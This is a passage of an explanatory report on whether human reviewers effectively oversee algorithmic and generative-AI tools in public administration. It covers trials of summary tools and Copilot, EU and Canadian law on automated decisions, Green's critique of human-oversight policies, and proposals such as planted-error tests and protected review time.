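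The Home Office's quality results are less reassuring than they look because, before the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore couldn't show what officials do with a faulty summary, and the 23 minutes don't include the time specialists spent checking. The summaries also lacked references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for it.

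None of the 11 officials interviewed thought a summary had influenced a decision. But if a summary left out a fact that an official never saw elsewhere, she couldn't report whether the omission had affected her decision. The policy-search tool is now available to all asylum decision-makers, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*.

The Copilot trials contain almost no evidence about casework. The Department for Work and Pensions left Jobcentre staff out of its trial and gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. It compared users with non-users, which is an improvement on the cross-government experiment, which reported 26 minutes saved a day but had no comparison group. But keen volunteers may differ from their colleagues in ways that statistical adjustments miss.

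The Department for Business and Trade made its estimates of time saved more realistic by counting time as lost if nobody used the output, or if the employee did the task only because she had Copilot. Ten minutes spent on unused slides counted as minus ten. The department found no evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. It also watched 11 people carry out tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that slides took over seven minutes less with Copilot but were worse and needed correcting.

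The Irish trial has the best evidence on quality, because the graders didn't know who had used AI. Staff with AI did well when the answer was in one section of a report and poorly when they had to combine information from throughout it. The same problem could arise in casework, where an official may have to compare statements a claimant made many pages apart. The tools used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may do better. The Los Angeles results depend less on any particular model, because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice themselves.

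Time savings could even reduce quality if managers respond by assigning more cases. In a survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, almost a third of generative AI users said it had increased what their workplace expected of them.

### What carries over from research on scores

Officials probably find it as hard to tell good advice from bad in text as in scores. Hotline workers in Allegheny County caught some faulty scores because they could look up a family's true history on another screen. A chatbot that quotes the relevant rule word for word could give caseworkers a similar check, as Gosciak and colleagues suggest, but only if the caseworkers have time to read the quote.

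Convenience probably also matters. Polish job counsellors had to write a justification to change a profile but not to accept it. A finished draft creates a similar imbalance, since approving it takes a moment and rewriting it may take half an hour. None of these trials measured how often this leads officials to approve a bad draft.

Fear of blame may give officials less reason to follow a chatbot's advice. A judge who rejects a recorded recommendation may have to explain herself, but a caseworker who ignores a chatbot's answer usually won't, because nobody else has seen it. The caseworker also can't defend a mistake by pointing to an official recommendation. Both reasons to follow the advice could return if the agency supplies the model's drafts and records what staff do with them.

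The override rates from bail courts and job centres don't apply to advice written by a language model, because they describe responses to one fixed recommendation per case. Researchers can't use a cut-off design when there is no score with a threshold, but they can still randomise who gets help from the model.

It is unclear whether officials follow text selectively. The Los Angeles researchers varied the invented clients' age and gender and found no effect on accuracy, but they didn't test ethnicity, and each question had a single right answer. With a chatbot, an official's prejudice could also affect the decision before any advice appears. A clerk might ask how to complete one applicant's claim, then ask for signs of undeclared income when the next applicant has a foreign surname. She could follow accurate answers to both questions and still treat the applicants unequally. Researchers would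 find this only by comparing the questions she asked.

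## Whether human review works as a safeguard

Many laws on automated decisions allow an agency to use software as long as a person can reject the result, on the assumption that the person will notice when it is wrong. The person is still the one who decides the case or completes the application even if they miss the error, as when a clerk accepts a wrong fraud score or a caseworker copies a chatbot's mistake.

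### What the law requires in Europe and Canada

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary website, it applies only if a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects or affects the person significantly. Article 22 then forbids the decision in principle, even if the person never invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* There are exceptions, for example where national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.

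Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency could try to avoid it by having a clerk approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in the leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. The lender decides whether to grant a loan, but the court held that calculating the score already counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's account that applicants with a low score were nearly always refused.

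The ruling concerned a company that sent its score to someone else, so it doesn't settle how Article 22 applies when a benefits office calculates its own. But it suggests that a decision may still fall under Article 22 when an official signs it, if she nearly always follows the score.

Officials can often agree with a score without relying on it much. Suppose two lenders each refuse 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. The first would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their income, while the second would have refused only 40. The score led to about 5 refusals at the first lender and 55 at the second, although their records look the same. To find out how much officials rely on a score, a regulator would need to know what they decide when they can't see it.

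A separate reform of EU data law included a proposal to weaken Article 22. Member states left that proposal out of a draft of their first compromise text, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital-rights campaign group EDRi.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include software for deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

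Agencies that use such a system must themselves assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, under Article 26 of the Act as adopted in 2024 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). *Automation bias in the AI Act* nevertheless argues that the law's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can add an on-screen warning but doesn't control a clerk's workload.

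The duty is also difficult to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can quickly see that the screen has a button for rejecting the advice, but would need an experiment to find out whether clerks press it in the right cases.

These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then generally must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it does not. A fraud model that an agency installed this year and left unchanged could run for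 almost four years before Article 14 applied to it.

Canada has a more direct rule. As of 2021, federal agencies using high-risk AI had to ensure that a person intervened during the process and made the final decision (Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*).

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who also worked on the experiment with risk scores for Black and white defendants, collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned either criminal-justice risk scores or Allegheny County's child-protection tool. The documents often appealed to human rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that oversight protects them. Those that mentioned research usually raised doubts about oversight, particularly that people rely too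 much on the algorithm's advice. Green notes that governments, by contrast, often defend the algorithms themselves as "evidence-based".

He first argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require. If that is right, a duty of review wastes officials' time and also makes a faulty system look acceptable. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 200 honest applicants a year. A legislature might reject the model on its own but accept it on the promise that a clerk will check every case. If the clerks catch 20 of the mistakes, 180 people still suffer the consequences, and the promise of review has removed the strongest political objection to the model.

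The promise of human review also changes who takes the blame. The company can point out that it only supplied advice, and the agency can point out that the clerk was free to reject it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in the clerk's position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator who had little control over what happened takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

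A person overseeing an automated system can have very little control over it, as a fatal accident in 2018 shows. A self-driving test car in the United States had been in autonomous mode for almost 20 minutes when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car alerted the driver to take over 0.2 seconds before the collision. A clerk reviewing an algorithm's recommendation has more time, but she may be just as unable to find an error if it is in a record she can't open.

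Blame doesn't always stop at the lowest level, however. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, brought down the government. Green's claim about blame is better understood as describing a risk that these policies create than what usually happens.

His claim about people's abilities also needs some qualification. It fits the bail judges and Swedish caseworkers whose overrides made decisions worse on average. It fits less well the judge in Wisconsin, who seems to have made better decisions than the software recommended, or the Colorado child-protection teams, who did about as well with a score as the algorithm would have alone.

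Green criticises relying on an official's judgement when the software produces a result. He would have agencies prove beforehand that the arrangement works. He opposes both letting software decide by itself and banning it from government.

### What would be lost without review

The best reply to Green is that officials have failed as reviewers mostly in jobs that gave them little chance to succeed. Polish counsellors had little time and had to justify every correction. By contrast, the hotline workers in Allegheny County, who often noticed when a score was too low, could look up a family's true history and investigate a call regardless of the score.

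Schmitz and Bryson (2025) make a similar argument in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* about "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility disappears between people and machines. They argue that these arrangements result from decisions about the technology and the institution and are not an inevitable effect of AI, so the people who made those decisions should answer for them. Schmitz and Bryson would allow AI in an agency only if it leaves clear human lines of accountability, the staff who use it can verify that it works correctly, and it doesn't weaken the agency's ability to carry out the law and provide long-term stability.

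The requirement that staff be able to verify the system is hard to meet. A clerk who sees only a score of 8 can't verify it, so under this framework most of the fault for a wrong referral would lie with whoever bought or designed the screen.

Review also matters for cases that nobody foresaw. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, call human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases, though they studied private lending. A simple count of mistakes can miss the value of such judgement. Suppose clerks review 1,000 decisions and correct 12 that would each have denied €5,000 in housing support to someone in unusual circumstances, but also make 30 routine mistakes that cost applicants €100 each. Review has added a net 18 mistakes but left applicants €57,000 better off overall.

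These figures are invented, and real clerks may not be good at recognising the unusual cases. But an agency that removed review would need another way to find those cases. Appeals help only people who know a decision was made, understand it was wrong and can wait for the answer.

Disagreement among officials can be useful too. Schmitz and Bryson take up the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's argument that civil servants' differing moral outlooks correct and complement one another. Some will question an instruction or report wrongdoing when their colleagues would not. If an agency replaced their judgement with one system, any blind spot in that system would affect every case.

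This reply is convincing about what review could do, but it makes the duty harder to satisfy. If review works only under certain conditions, a law that requires human review without securing those conditions gives applicants very little protection. Green and his critics therefore agree more than they first appear to. They disagree most about what an agency should do while the evidence is missing, and Green would have it wait.

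### Do reviewers stop discriminatory advice?

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human review directly in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy, who were not civil servants.

Before that, 528 members of the public had acted as applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to return to the lender. Each professional then looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums the chosen applicant had solved or how much money the applicant had returned.

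One group decided alone. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The last saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned people in this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Professionals | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
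| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | Favoured neither | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was 2 points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Yet the generic AI shifted their preference from women to men. Biased advice can evidently change who gets a job even when the people choosing ignore much of it.

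Human review may still have reduced the discrimination in the experiment without removing it. No group let the AI decide alone, but a system that strongly favoured men would probably have chosen fewer women than the professionals did, since they often disregarded it. They also disregarded useful advice, as most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. Their results support this only in part. People's stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as with no AI. Someone who preferred German applicants and ignored the advice would have produced the same pattern of following and overriding.

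The payments are a reason to be cautious about applying the results to government. On the researchers' data, the generic AI was right about 91 or 92 percent of the time and the fair one 84.5 percent, though the researchers did not test either on new applicants. Professionals who wanted to earn more therefore had a reason to accept discriminatory advice. A benefit clerk gets no such bonus, and equal treatment is part of her job, so she might resist biased advice more strongly. But she might also fail to recognise it, since real fraud models seldom come with a warning that they discriminate.

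Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If clerks think the same way, they are unlikely to stop discrimination that results from their own agency's policy. Summarizing the experiment, the European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The evidence supports this, at least for reviewers without clear instructions on when to intervene.

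Twelve quick choices also can't show how review changes over months. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) reports that in his own research, tools that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When these tools later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at detecting even obvious errors. A pilot that lasts a few weeks may therefore make reviewers look more vigilant than they will be a year later.

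### Explanations and training

In an experiment by Selten and colleagues, one-sentence explanations had no significant effect on police officers' trust, but better explanations might have more effect. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, particularly when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to examine the advice.

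This suggests that an explanation should give a clerk something she can check. A note that "household composition" raised the score gives her little to check, but if the screen shows that the municipality still lists an adult son at the address, she can call and ask whether he has moved out.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows that explaining an AI's recommendations may not be enough to stop people from following biased ones. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade, so people using the generic AI could see it giving a man a better grade for being a man. They followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. The explanations may still have had some effect, because the experiment had no group without them for comparison.

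European law has become less strict about training. The AI Act's original Article 4 required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Since the 2026 amendment, organisations only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The experience of Snow's social workers and Pennsylvania's judges gives little reason to expect much from general training courses.

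More specific training may be worth testing. Spatola recommends teaching staff how they make decisions with software, as well as how to operate it. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions were correct. Colorado's child-protection teams learned from examples what their score left out, but the trial compared decisions made with and without the score, so it can't show whether the training helped.

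### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

Some agencies, such as the Polish job centres, have required staff to give a reason for overriding a recommendation but not for accepting one. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove this imbalance. The laboratory flight experiments offer some support for the idea, since people who had to answer for their accuracy showed less automation bias. For officials, though, the evidence for this proposal is only indirect.

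Requiring a written explanation for each decision could easily become a formality. A clerk who accepts 40 recommendations a day will soon have a stock sentence to paste in. An agency could instead pick four of the 40 at random after she has decided, and ask her which document in the file supported each decision. If each answer took five minutes, this would take 20 minutes a day. She wouldn't know in advance which files the agency would pick, so she would have some reason to read them all.

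Recorded reasons are also useful for improving the software, because they can reveal facts and rules it leaves out, as they did in Sweden.

### Planted errors and second reviewers

The most direct way to check reviewers is to give them wrong advice and see whether they catch it. The Parliament Magazine article called for mandatory tests of human oversight while the AI Act was still a draft. Experiments with Greek teachers and with caseworkers in Los Angeles show that such tests are feasible with professionals. These experiments measured how people respond to errors, but not whether regular checks make reviewers more careful, which an agency would want to know before introducing such checks.

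A small test is a poor measure of an individual clerk's ability. If passing requires catching at least 8 of 10 planted errors, a clerk who catches 80 percent in the long run will still fail almost a third of the time. If 30 clerks each took the test, the agency could estimate the office's overall detection rate to within about 5 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the clerks differed a lot. The test should also include plenty of correct advice, because a clerk who rejects everything will catch every error.

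The AI Act requires a second reviewer only for software that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. This exception covers many of the situations where a false match could do the most harm.

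Adding a second reviewer helps less if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose one reviewer misses 30 of 100 wrong recommendations. If a second, equally accurate reviewer made unrelated mistakes, only about 9 would get past both. But if 20 of the 30 got through because nothing in the file contradicted them, the second reviewer would miss those 20 too, and about 21 would get past both. A second reviewer with access to different records would probably be more useful than one who reads the same screen.

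Workers at Allegheny County's hotline needed a supervisor's approval to close a call with the mandatory label, but not to investigate it. The rule may have protected some children in danger, but it also made false alarms harder to reject. The results from Colorado's teams are more encouraging, although it is unclear how much having more people involved contributed to them.

### Time to read the file

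Spatola recommends that agencies evaluate whether staff can realistically examine the advice under time pressure. An agency can start by comparing the hours that proper review would take with the hours its reviewers have. If the software makes 1,000 recommendations a week and a proper check takes 15 minutes, the agency needs 250 hours of review a week. Two reviewers who each work 36 hours a week have 72 hours, which is enough to spend about four minutes on every recommendation or to check 288 of them properly.

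The agency should make that choice openly. It could send the reviewers every recommendation to stop a payment and a random sample of the rest. Calling the four-minute version a full review would give applicants a formal safeguard that doesn't protect them in practice.

Protected time is still a proposal, supported only by indirect evidence from officials. The Polish figures can't show how much extra time alone would have helped, because counsellors were short of time and the written justifications also discouraged them. A trial could give some teams fewer files and compare how many planted errors they and the other teams caught. The agency could also use the results to calculate the cost of each additional correction.

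### Proof before an agency starts

Green proposes requiring an agency to first justify its use of an algorithm in a written report, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that their oversight of it works. The public would then have to review and approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm. Adding a human reviewer would not make a system acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is poorly suited to the decision.

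The trials in Colorado and Wisconsin show that an agency can test with real officials whether a score improves their decisions. Testing whether human review improves on the software alone is harder. The most direct test would need a group of cases that the software decides alone, which Article 22 may forbid. An agency can instead give staff closed files in which the right answer is now known and compare their decisions with the software's.

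Waiting for proof delays any benefit a tool has. If the fall in injuries in Colorado was real, children in a county that waited two years to adopt a similar tool would have missed that benefit. Small agencies may also have too few cases for a useful trial, and they could rely on another agency's results only if their staff, workload and records were similar.

Public approval can also have unexpected effects. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission responded to public objections by removing so much from its tool that judges had little reason to use it, but the state ran it anyway. The consultation probably prevented some harm. Green's first stage might have stopped the reduced version, because the commission would have had to show that it improved sentencing.

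Evidence from before the launch can also go out of date. Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits, and Spatola's research suggests that reviewers may become less alert as they get used to a system. He therefore recommends monitoring over-reliance after the launch. An agency could repeat its test with closed files every year and after each major change to the software. It could stop using the recommendations if its reviewers no longer caught enough of the errors.
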